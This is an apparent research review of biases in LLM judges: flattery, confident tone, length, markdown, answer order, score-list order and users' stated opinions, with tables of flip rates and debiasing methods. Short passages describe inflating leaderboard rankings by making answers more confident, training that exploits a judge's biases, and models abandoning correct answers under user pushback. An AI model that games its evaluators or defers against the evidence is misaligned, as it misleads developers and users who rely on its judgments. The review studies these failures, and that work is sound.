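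When nothing encourages a model to fake its answers, the question format may make little difference. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 situations and either chose one of three strategies for handling their emotions or rated all three. The links between personality and strategy were largely the same in both formats.

A model's description of a character may also be a poor guide to the model's behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a case in which Mixtral-8×7B scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on a questionnaire but 5 out of 5 when it chose how to act in a described situation. Similarly, a model that resists faking on a questionnaire could still give an answer a higher grade because it contains a compliment.

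## Experiments that add flattery, confidence or length to an answer

If a judge gives a compliment the same weight in both formats, comparing answers should neither remove nor increase its effect. Researchers can test this more directly on judge models than on applicants. They change only an answer's tone or length, then ask the model to judge it again.

### Rewriting the losing answer

Tripathi and colleagues used MT-Bench answers written by six chatbots, ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. Their judges were four open models, one small and one large from each of the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer, and asked the judge again. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer. Pairwise judges saw each pair in both orders and could call a tie, while pointwise judges scored each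 answer from 1 to 7.

One MT-Bench question asks how many people boarded a bus at the terminal. The correct answer is 38, but a chatbot answered 15. o3-mini rewrote the chatbot's answer under instructions to preserve any mistakes, so the confident version reads "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal." The flattering version thanks the user for an interesting problem, then gives the same number. A third version, meant to test wordiness, is full of academic vocabulary, so it changes the style as well as the length.

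| Feature added to the losing answer | Verdicts flipped, pointwise | Verdicts flipped, pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Long, complex wording | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Flattering tone | 9.7% | 34.9% |

These figures are averages over the four judges, which responded similarly to flattery. It flipped 32.0% to 37.5% of their pairwise verdicts and 7.5% to 10.5% of their pointwise ones. In another test, the large Llama model favored flattering answers more than the small one, and the researchers suggest that more capable models may be more sensitive to such cues. On MT-Bench, however, the large model changed its verdicts slightly less often than the small one (32.0% against 34.0%).

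The experiment has no neutral rewrite as a control. Since o3-mini is a much better writer than LLaMA-13B, it may have made some clumsy answers clearer without changing their facts, and a judge could reasonably reward that. Some verdicts might also have changed after any rewording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI judges compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. That figure can't be subtracted from the 35%, because Yagubyan chose closely matched answers and let the judges' output vary at random, whereas Tripathi and colleagues read the judges' probabilities directly. But it suggests that flattery caused fewer than 35% of the verdicts to flip.

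Both formats used the same rewrites, so neither problem explains why pairwise verdicts flipped almost four times as often. Pointwise judges may resist flattery better, or their scores may be too coarse to show its effect.

### Resistance or coarse scoring?

Tripathi and colleagues tested judges on answers of equal quality, using 400 prompts that each contained a question and three formatting rules a program could check. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three rules, then produced confident, wordy and flattering versions that still followed them. The researchers told the judges to consider only the formatting rules, so the correct verdict was always a tie.

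| Share of ties | Small Llama | Large Llama | Small Qwen | Large Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 84.6% | 93.2% | 86.5% | 88.0% |
| Pairwise | 2.4% | 3.2% | 6.5% | 7.3% |

The pointwise judges look far more accurate here, but the test makes ties easy for them. An answer that follows every rule deserves the top score of 7, so a confident tone can't raise it. Tied scores can also hide a preference. Wang and colleagues found that when a judge's most likely scores for two answers tied, the average of its possible scores still favored the better answer about 70% of the time. A tie can presumably hide a small bias in the same way.

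The answers may not always have been as equal as intended. One prompt asked about the weather in the Arctic and required more than five words in capitals. The original answer had nine and the confident version had 22. Both followed the rule, but a judge asked which answer follows the format better might prefer the confident version for its extra capitals.

Answers of unequal quality are a better test. GPT-4 wrote answers that broke one, two or all three of the rules, and the researchers made them sound more confident. Without the added confidence, the two large judges usually ranked the compliant answer higher in both formats, most reliably when the other answer broke several rules. The confident tone sharply reduced pairwise accuracy for answers that broke one or two rules, but pointwise accuracy stayed about the same.

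Coarse scoring can't explain this result. If the scores were too coarse to reflect a broken rule, the pointwise judges would have tied these pairs from the start. Suppose a judge subtracts 1 point for a broken rule and adds 0.4 for a confident tone. The compliant answer should then win in both formats. It can lose the comparison only if the judge gives the tone more weight than the broken rule when it sees both answers together.

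Coarse scoring probably inflates the pointwise advantage on answers of equal quality, but some of the advantage is real resistance. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 26-point difference in flip rates comes from each. It also tested only confidence, though the similar flip rates make it reasonable to infer that flattery works the same way.

### Attractive answers that ignore the question

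Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *The Comparative Trap*, that comparing answers makes judges easier to distract. They tested judges on 319 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other looks better but doesn't. In one pair, the user asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer follows the instruction by describing a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. The other lists uses of AI in cars, medicine and finance.

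The judges also evaluated 358 ordinary pairs from the chat part of RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known preference. The figures below are the percentages of pairs in which the judge preferred the right answer.

| Judge | LLMBar, pointwise | LLMBar, pairwise | RewardBench chat, pointwise | RewardBench chat, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 75.7 | 88.0 |
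| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 91.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 88.6 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 90.2 | 93.9 |

Random guessing would get 50% on LLMBar. GPT-3.5 did much worse when comparing answers, so the attractive wrong answers must have misled it systematically. Pointwise scoring did better, and coarse scores can't explain why, because each score was an average over the judge's possible scores, which produces few ties. But its advantage shrank from 16 points with GPT-3.5 to 2 with GPT-4o, which suggests that comparing answers hurts stronger judges less.

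Jeong and colleagues read the weaker judge's explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts, and 64 of them correctly described the weaknesses of the answer it then chose. In one case, the judge compared two witty headlines about a study of spinach and intelligence. Its explanation included the point that the wrong headline might be exaggerated, but it chose that headline for being more engaging. This fits the result for confident answers that break the rules, where comparison seems to change how much weight the judge gives a fault.

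### Two hybrid formats

Jeong and colleagues designed PREPAIR to keep the benefits of both formats. The judge analyzes each answer in a separate request, then receives both answers and their analyses and picks a winner. On LLMBar, this raised pairwise accuracy for all six judges tested. GPT-3.5 went from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o mini from 68.0% to 78.1%, making both about as accurate as when they scored answers separately. GPT-4o improved only slightly because it had little room to improve.

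Analyzing each answer in a separate request matters, at least for weaker judges. When GPT-3.5 wrote the same two analyses in one request with both answers in view, its accuracy was only 37.6%. The method needs an extra request for each answer, but a developer can save the analysis and reuse it in other comparisons. It also lowered agreement with people on MT-Bench by about 3 points for GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini.

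In the hybrid format of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, the judge scores both answers in one request, so it sees a second answer without having to choose between them. They tested it on the hard chat questions in RewardBench, most of which come from LLMBar. The figures below are accuracies when the judge writes no reasoning and the average of its possible verdicts is used.

| Judge | Scores each answer alone | Sees both and scores each | Sees both and picks one |
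|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 70.8% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 58.8% | 45.0% | 44.1% |
| Mistral, 7B | 49.1% | 39.3% | 36.3% |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 54.4% | 43.0% | 50.7% |

All four judges did 9 to 14 points worse when they scored the two answers together than when they scored them alone. Seeing the other answer therefore seems to cause much of the drop, and letting the judge score the answers instead of choosing between them doesn't prevent it. GPT-4o even did better when it had to choose. This is evidence that forced choice itself isn't the cause, although difficult questions test more than susceptibility to tone.

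### Where comparison agrees better with people

Judges usually do better on ordinary answers when they compare them. In Jeong and colleagues' RewardBench test, all four judges agreed with the known preference more often when comparing answers than when scoring them separately. The pointwise scores were again averages with few ties, so comparison must have helped the judges assess quality, not just break ties. The effect may depend on the judge, however. Wang and colleagues found that across all of RewardBench, GPT-4o did best with pairwise choices, while the three smaller judges did better scoring each answer separately.

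Asking a judge to compare two answers, instead of scoring each separately, may make it much better at picking the better one. Landesberg measured how much of the possible improvement over a random pick each format captured, where 100% means always picking the better answer. With GPT-5 as the judge, separate scores captured 21.1% and pairwise verdicts captured 61.2%. But with four answers and the cost of the requests counted, comparing every pair did worse than scoring, both for GPT-4.1 mini and in a small pilot with GPT-5.

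*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent to a well-matched personality test. It uses pairs of replies that are alike in style, completeness and detail, but one reply misuses something the user said earlier, for example by insisting on online-only options after the user agreed to a hybrid one. When judges assessed one reply at a time, the best model recognized 63.9% of the replies that neglected relevant information from the user, while people recognized 94.4%. Judging replies one at a time can therefore miss real faults even when the replies are matched in style. Comparing the two replies might catch more of these faults, since the replies differ mainly in substance.

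Scoring answers separately can also miss real but subtle changes. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a method meant to make a model's answers emphasize chosen values more. In pairwise comparisons, the altered answers won on emphasis of those values 55% to 65% of the time, but scores from 0 to 10 barely correlated with how strongly the researchers had altered the model. A developer who used only those scores might have concluded that the method did nothing.

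Different judges also agree more when they compare answers than when they score them. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), four judges evaluated 12 systems. When they gave scores on a 0–5 rubric, their disagreement was about as large as the differences between the systems. When they chose between each system's answers and those of GPT-4o mini, the variance from disagreement was about a hundredth of the variance between systems. But judges can agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for confident answers, and adding more judges of the same kind won't reveal it.

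### Gaming a leaderboard

Developers have an incentive to produce answers like the attractive wrong ones in LLMBar if a pairwise judge ranks their models, even though those answers may seem artificial. Tripathi and colleagues tried this kind of manipulation with the six MT-Bench chatbots. They computed one set of Elo ratings from pairwise verdicts and another from scores converted into wins and losses. They then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more confident and computed the ratings again.

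With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the lowest three models in the pairwise ranking were GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B, and all three climbed considerably even though the content of their answers had not improved. The pointwise ranking changed less, but its lowest three had been GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4, so it placed GPT-4 below Alpaca-13B, a small early model. This ranking was harder to manipulate, but I wouldn't rely on it to identify the best model.

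Training can exploit a judge's biases without anyone intending it. A developer who trains a model against a judge should therefore worry more about LLMBar-style failures than one who compares a few models that were never optimized for that judge.

### Newer judges

Several 2026 studies tested stronger judges, but none repeated Tripathi and colleagues' comparison of formats using flattering rewrites. Their results on length seem to conflict. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the pairwise verdict was below 0.011 for every judge.

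*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) instead used 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which chose the shorter answer slightly more often. Norman and colleagues had tested the same Llama and Gemini models and found correlations of practically zero.

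The rewriting experiment is the better test of padding, despite its small size. Natural pairs differ in many ways besides length, and those differences can easily hide an effect of padding. When the shorter answer had been cut so that it left something out, all five judges in Soumik's study chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so they were not simply counting words.

Formatting had a larger effect than length. Soumik gave the judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and similar formatting. On the same scale, the preference for markdown was +0.40 to +0.76 for four of the five judges and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Markdown might make an answer easier to read, so two people also judged 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while those four judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The four judges therefore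 favored markdown well beyond what these two readers found useful.

Tone still affects newer models' judgments. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that the bias score for length fell from 16 with GPT-3.5 Turbo to between 1 and 3 with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the score for emotional tone rose from 17 to between 29 and 38. A judge can get a high score by either penalizing or rewarding emotional language, so the increase is not evidence that newer judges favor flattery more. But it does make it unlikely that better models have solved the problem of tone in general.

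The language of an answer can also distract a judge. *Fairness or Fluency?* tested seven judges, including GPT-5.1, on choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer to an exam question, with one answer in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the correct answer was in English too, so they favored English answers. One possible reason is that judges prefer text they find predictable, but the preference for English remained when the researchers accounted for predictability. Earlier studies found that pointwise judges also give lower scores to answers in less common languages, so scoring each answer separately doesn't reliably remove this bias.

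### Learning from pairs, then scoring alone

A judge may get some of the benefit of comparison without seeing two answers at once. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) used paired examples only in training. They started with answers labeled as meeting or failing a criterion, such as factual correctness. For each one, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote another answer to the same question that should get the opposite label but have a similar style, length and topic. A second model checked each pair with the answers in both orders.

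This applies desirability matching to training. Because the two answers in a pair are similar in tone and length, the judge can't learn to tell them apart by either and has to learn the criterion. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on both single answers and pairs, then had it judge single answers on six criteria. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

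| Training | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Single answers only | 87.9 |
| Single answers and pairs | 90.4 |

Adding the pairs improved the result for all six criteria, but most of the gain came from training on single answers. The trained judge also beat Gemini 3.6 Flash, which scored 78.6 without training on these criteria. Zangooei and colleagues did not test whether the judge resisted flattery or a confident tone. They could test this by applying Tripathi and colleagues' rewrites to their test answers and comparing the judge trained on pairs with the one trained only on single answers.

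## Experiments that change the order of the options

Every pairwise prompt has to put one answer first. Tripathi and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, which kept the order from distorting their flattery results. The same procedure can measure how much the order matters.

### Counting verdicts that follow the slot

Suppose a judge compares the two replies about the boiled egg twice, once with the plain reply first and once with the flattering one first. If it prefers the plain reply both times, the order made no difference. If it answers "A" both times, it has chosen whichever reply came first. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge's preferred reply changes when the order is swapped, and position consistency is the share on which it stays the same.

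A high flip rate doesn't prove a bias, because a judge that chose at random would flip on about half of all pairs without favoring either slot. Researchers therefore also count which slot the judge picks when its verdict flips, and repeat prompts in the same order to measure how much the verdicts vary by chance.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges* (not the paper by Soumik with the same title), did all of this with 15 judges. On the 80 MT-Bench questions, the judges compared answers from 30 chatbots with those of Vicuna-13B and could not declare a tie. On DevBench, a software development benchmark, they compared ten models with a human baseline and were allowed to declare ties. The table gives some of the results, and its second column shows how often a judge gave its most common verdict when the researchers repeated a prompt unchanged.

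| Judge | Repeats that agree, MT-Bench | Consistent when swapped, MT-Bench | Consistent when swapped, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% | 82% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 82% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 80% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 76% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96% | 70% | 76% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 89% | 57% | 23% |

Repeating the same prompt almost never changed GPT-4o's verdict, but swapping the order of the answers changed it on about a quarter of the MT-Bench pairs, a difference that chance can't explain.

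The position a judge favored also depended on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no position preference on MT-Bench but favored the second answer on DevBench, where GPT-4 favored the first. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's order effect on one task and use it to correct the judge's results on another.

### Newer judges and closer answers

Norman and colleagues measured flip rates for 17 judges in spring 2026. They used MT-Bench and also JudgeBench, whose pairs have an objectively correct choice in subjects such as mathematics and coding.

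| Judge | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Average of all 17 | 9.9% | 17.3% |

The best judges almost never change their verdict when the options are reordered. Newer models aren't always more consistent, since GPT-5.4 changes its verdict more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which both came out before it. The researchers switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the same judges might do better or worse in ordinary use.

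Qwen 3 8B gave the most reproducible verdicts of all 17 judges on repeated prompts, but it also had the highest flip rate on MT-Bench when the order of the options changed. Repeating prompts would therefore not have exposed the worst cases of order bias.

Older judges mostly favored the first answer, as Zheng and colleagues found in 2023, but some newer ones favor the second. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports swap tests on summaries of news articles. Order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs. In both orders, it chose whichever summary came second on 794 of those pairs and whichever came first on one. GPT-4o mini also strongly favored the second summary (273 pairs against 27), while DeepSeek V4 Flash was more balanced (68 against 38).

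In theory, order matters most when two answers are close in quality. If coming first adds 0.3 points to an answer's score, it can reverse the verdict on answers 0.2 points apart but not on answers 2 points apart. Shi and colleagues report this pattern for every judge they tested. The further a chatbot's win rate was from 50%, the more consistent the verdicts on its answers were.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because they calculated the win rate from the same verdicts and counted every inconsistent pair as a tie, so flips automatically pull the win rate toward 50%. If all of a chatbot's pairs flipped, its win rate would be exactly 50%, however good its answers were. A chatbot with a win rate of 90% must have had consistent verdicts on at least 80% of its pairs. A better test would measure the quality gap with human ratings or a different judge.

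JudgeBench gives some independent support. One answer in each pair is right and the other wrong, but a judge that can't solve the problem may see little difference between them. Flip rates rose from MT-Bench to JudgeBench for 13 of the 17 judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, flipped less often there than on MT-Bench. This suggests that flip rates depend on how different the answers seem to the judge.

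### When averaging works

The usual remedy for order effects is to ask the question in both orders and average the results. Suppose a judge picks answer A in 80% of trials when A is first and in 40% when A is second. The average is 60%, and the order of the answers moves the rate 20 points above or below it.

This is exactly right if coming first always adds the same number of percentage points. It can't always do so, because an answer that already wins 95% of the time has only 5 points left to gain. In the models of Thurstone and Bradley and Terry, the bonus for coming first is instead added to the difference in strength, before the formula turns that difference into a probability:

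P(first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁ − θ₂ + p))

Davidson and Beaver proposed an order term of this kind in 1977, and *DIAL* (2026) builds on that line of work to correct judge models. In the example, p comes out at about 0.9, and without it A would win 62% of the time instead of 60%. The error is small here, but it grows with the order effect:

| Order effect p | A's win rate without it | A first | A second | Average |
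|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 62% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 98% | 89% | 94% |
| 2.0 | 62% | 92% | 18% | 55% |
| 2.0 | 95% | 99% | 73% | 86% |

Averaging always pulls the result toward 50%, but under this model it never changes which answer is ahead, so a developer who only wants to know the winner can safely average. On a leaderboard, however, averaging makes the gaps between models too small. In the last row, the Elo gap should be about 520 points, but the averaged win rate gives about 320.

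Averaging can mislead more seriously if the bonus for coming first depends on the answer. Suppose A should win 60% of the time, but going first adds 30 percentage points for A and only 10 for B. A then wins 90% of the time when first and 50% when second, for an average of 70%. A judge would produce the same two win rates if A should win 70% of the time and going first added 20 points for either answer, so these rates alone can't distinguish the two judges.

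Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, designed a check for whether order effects depend on content. Most of their pairs had one answer with source citations and one without, and the control pairs had two identical answers. If an order effect appears only when one answer has citations, it must depend on content. But identical answers are a poor test of a judge's general order effect if ties are allowed, because the judge can detect that they are identical. Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always called such pairs a tie, although the same judges had strong position biases elsewhere.

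### Averaging or declaring a tie

Many developers use a stricter rule, counting a win only if the judge picks the same option in both orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) applies this rule when it uses GPT-5.1 to compare question-answering systems.

The two rules are more alike than they seem. If the judge in the 80% and 40% example decides independently each time, the results are:

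| First verdict and second verdict | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| A wins both times | 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% |
| B wins both times | 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% |
| The verdicts disagree | 56% |

If each tie counts as half a win, A's score is 32 + 28 = 60%, the same as the average. The rules give different results only if the developer discards the ties, which raises A's win rate to 32 / 44 = 73%. On a leaderboard that counts ties as half a win, the strict rule therefore removes no more bias than averaging does, but it prevents a developer from declaring a winner on a pair where the judge's verdict changed with the order.

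The strict rule, which records a tie whenever the two orders produce different verdicts, also throws away information about how strongly the judge preferred each answer. Suppose the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A is first and 45% when A is second. The verdicts disagree, so the rule records a tie, but the average of 67.5% still favors A.

Wang and colleagues compared two ways of combining a judge's results from both orders of the options. The first chooses a verdict for each order and then combines the verdicts, while the second averages the probabilities across orders and then chooses. Ties counted as half a point. For Llama 3.1 8B, averaging first raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench. GPT-4o's verdicts changed with the order much less often, and its accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 88.1% to 88.4%.

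Averaging first also has a drawback, because it picks a winner even when the evidence is slight. The small judge's mean squared error on RewardBench, which penalizes confident mistakes, rose from 0.240 to 0.265. Reporting the averaged probability instead of a winner lowered the error to 0.222 with nearly the same accuracy, so this seems the best option when developers can get the probabilities. Often they can't, as Norman and colleagues note that most of the providers in their study don't reveal them.

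Whether a tie is a loss depends on the pair of answers. Zhao and colleagues distinguish ties between equivalent answers, which are correct, from ties that hide a difference people can see. The ties they studied came from strict instructions to ignore citations, but the distinction also applies to ties that come from swapping the order of the answers. If two answers are equally good and the judge merely prefers whichever comes first, a tie is the right result.

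### Longer lists

A list of three or more answers gives a judge more positions to favor. Shi and colleagues had four judges pick the best of three MT-Bench answers, rotating the list so that each answer appeared once in each position. GPT-4o chose the same answer every time on 68% of the lists, compared with 76% consistency on pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's consistency fell from 82% on pairs to 67% on lists of three, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 70% to 34%.

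Much of this drop may come from the stricter test, which requires three verdicts to agree instead of two. A judge choosing at random would be consistent on half of the pairs but only a ninth of the lists. GPT-3.5's result is still poor, but the smaller declines don't show that lists make judges more biased.

Rotation also leaves the relative order of the answers unbalanced. The rotations of three answers are ABC, BCA and CAB, so each answer comes first once, but A comes before B in two of the three. Adding the same lists in reverse corrects this but doubles the number of orders to test.

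The ranking method with the least position bias isn't necessarily the most accurate. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank six answers to each MT-Bench question, either directly or after comparing every pair within the same request. Direct ranking showed more position bias than ranking after pairwise comparison (a correlation between place and verdict of 0.056, against 0.033), but it agreed with people more often (86.8% of the time, against 80.8%). Both correlations are small, so other errors probably mattered much more than order.

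### Scores have an order too

Order may affect even a judge that scores one answer at a time. Its instructions often list the possible scores with a description of each, from "Score 1" to "Score 5", and the judge may favor a score because of its place in that list.

In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open models for position bias in scoring chatbot answers, stories and summaries. They presented each list of five scores in ten orders, so that every score appeared twice in every position. A judge without position bias would then choose each position 20% of the time, regardless of the answers' quality. On the summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B preferred the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was almost even.

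This bias probably does less harm than order bias in pairwise judging. Developers normally list the scores from 1 to 5 for every answer, so a judge biased toward the last option gives extra 5s. This leniency mostly cancels when the same judge scores both answers, whereas the order in a pairwise prompt favors one answer over the other. But the extra 5s can still hide differences between good answers.

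Xu and colleagues consider the practical effect large. When they averaged scores over the ten orders instead of using the normal order ten times, the top-ranked answer out of four changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias may not explain all of these changes. At the setting they used, repeating the normal order gives nearly the same whole-number score each time, so several answers can tie for first, and averaging over different orders would separate them. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had hardly any overall preference for any position, changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts.

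Telling the judge to ignore the order of the scores made almost no difference. Showing it worked examples of a very low and a very high score reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging over several orders was more useful. Ten orders improved agreement with human ratings, and three orders gave 70% of that improvement, while repeating the normal order ten times gave 8% of it. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones.

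The length of the scale also affects the bias. Finer scales reduce ties, but for five of the six judges the bias was lowest with three or five possible scores. For Gemma 3 27B, it roughly doubled when the number of possible scores rose from five to nine.

The order of the criteria can also bias the scores when a prompt asks for several at once. Qwen3.5-9B scored stories for engagement 0.52 points above its usual level when that criterion came first, and 0.25 points below when it came fourth. The largest such difference in the study, for the same judge on summaries, was 0.80 points on a five-point scale. A developer can avoid this by asking for one score per request. Keeping the criteria in the same order should at least make the effect similar for every answer.

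### Order in personality tests

*JudgeLM* (2023) found that its own specially trained judge preferred the first answer. People have position biases too, and the paper cites studies of human choices by Blunch (1984) and by Raghubir and Valenzuela (2006). Neither study concerned forced-choice personality tests, so they don't show how strongly order affects a choice between "I finish what I start" and "I stay calm when plans change".

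A moderate order effect would do little harm there, as long as every applicant sees the statements in the same order. In the Thurstonian model, the probability of choosing the first statement depends on μ₁ − μ₂, a constant that the software estimates from everyone's answers. If coming first makes a statement more attractive by the same amount p for everyone, the software estimates μ₁ − μ₂ + p, which doesn't affect the comparison between Ana and Ben.

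The protection fails if people differ in how much the order sways them. If Ben is tired and ticks the first statement in every block while Ana reads carefully, his score will depend on which traits the designer put first. The designer can reduce this effect by putting each trait first in about half of its pairs. The designer can also randomize the order for each applicant, but p then differs between applicants and the constant can no longer absorb it, so the scoring model needs a separate order term.

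A developer who uses a judge model can't rely on the same protection, because the constant that absorbs the order effect is the very difference in quality between the two answers that the developer wants to measure. If the order were fixed, the developer would credit the answer in the favored position with quality it doesn't have.

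## Experiments on a user's stated opinion and how the answer is requested

A developer chooses which answer comes first but doesn't control what else users tell the judge. A remark such as "I think answer B is better" helps only one answer, so in theory comparing the two answers doesn't cancel its effect.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested this on 500 questions, each with two machine-written answers. Six models had to name the better answer with a single letter. Just before that instruction, the prompt contained a remark for or against answer A, ranging from "I think maybe it's A" to an expression of certainty. The researchers measured deference as

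S = log₁₀ (share of verdicts for A when the remark favors A / share when the remark opposes A)

A judge that ignores the remark scores 0, and one that picks A ten times as often when the remark favors A scores 1. All six models had positive averages. Claude Opus 4.6 deferred least, averaging 0.25, which means about 1.8 times as many verdicts for A when the remark favors A. Mistral Large 3 averaged 1.35, which would mean about 22 times as many.

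That second figure is probably inflated. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers add one millionth to both shares, so a model that never picks A against the user's opinion can score almost 6. A model that did so in one of the 500 pairs could score at most 2.7. Mistral reached 5.97 with one kind of remark, and a few such scores raise an average a lot. Still, all six models deferred more when comparing answers than when judging moral disputes, perhaps because it is often unclear which answer is better.

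Scoring answers one at a time doesn't prevent deference either. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which developers use in training to give each reply a single score. Each prompt contained a question and the words "I think the answer is", followed by a suggested answer. When the suggestion was wrong, reward models switched to it in 12% to 87% of the cases they otherwise got right, depending on the model and the questions. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so their results don't show which format makes a judge defer less.

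### The same argument as a reply and as a rival

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, varied how they presented a model with an opposing answer. They had eight models answer 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five datasets and explain their reasoning. They then paired each tested model's answer with a different answer from another model. One question asked which fallacy someone commits by responding to an argument with a sarcastic "Yeah, right". Llama 4 Maverick chose "appeal to indignation", while DeepSeek-V3 chose "horse laugh". They chose the pairs so that exactly one answer was correct, and the model being tested had given it about half the time.

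Each model then received the other answer, with its full reasoning, in two ways. In the conversation, the other answer came as the user's next message, and the model had to weigh it against its own analysis and pick a final option. In the side-by-side version, the model received a new prompt with the question and both answers, and had to say which was correct.

The table shows how often each model accepted the other answer. Net correction is the acceptance rate when the other answer was right minus the rate when it was wrong, in percentage points.

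| Model | Accepted, conversation | Accepted, side by side | Net correction, conversation | Net correction, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | 11.3 | 26.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | 22.4 | 35.8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | 31.0 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | 19.8 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 18.1 | 18.8 |
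| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 25.5 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | 27.3 | 23.4 |
| Average | 56.1% | 43.6% | 21.1 | 24.6 |

Seven of the eight models gave in less often when they saw the answers side by side, while GPT-4o mini gave in more often. On average, the models abandoned a right answer 45% of the time in conversation and 31% side by side. But they also accepted fewer good corrections, 66% in conversation and 56% side by side. If half of the first answers are right, these rates give a final accuracy of about 61% in conversation and 62% side by side.

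Thurstone's model can separate a general reluctance to switch from better judgment. Suppose a model switches when the pull of the other answer, plus random error with a standard deviation of 1, is above zero. The inverse of the cumulative normal distribution then turns each acceptance rate into a pull:

| | Pull of a right answer | Pull of a wrong answer | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
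| Conversation | 0.42 | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Side by side | 0.14 | −0.49 | −0.18 | 0.64 |

The average pull fell by 0.33, while the difference between right and wrong answers grew by about 0.1. So the models mostly became harder to persuade, and only slightly better at telling when they should be persuaded. This is a rough calculation because it averages over eight quite different models.

The slight improvement comes from two of the models. Net correction rose by 15 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 13 for Llama 4 Scout, which had accepted nearly everything in conversation. For the other six models, the average change was close to zero. Kim and Khashabi advise users who want to correct a model to start a new session and present the disagreement as an evaluation task. That seems like good advice for a model that gives in to almost anyone, but their results give little reason to expect more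 accurate answers from the others.

### What else changed between the two prompts

The side-by-side prompt contained no user opinion. Both versions ended with the model picking one option, so the experiment did not compare a rating with a forced choice. It shows what happens when a developer removes the user from the dispute, but it doesn't show that a judge resists an opinion that remains in the prompt.

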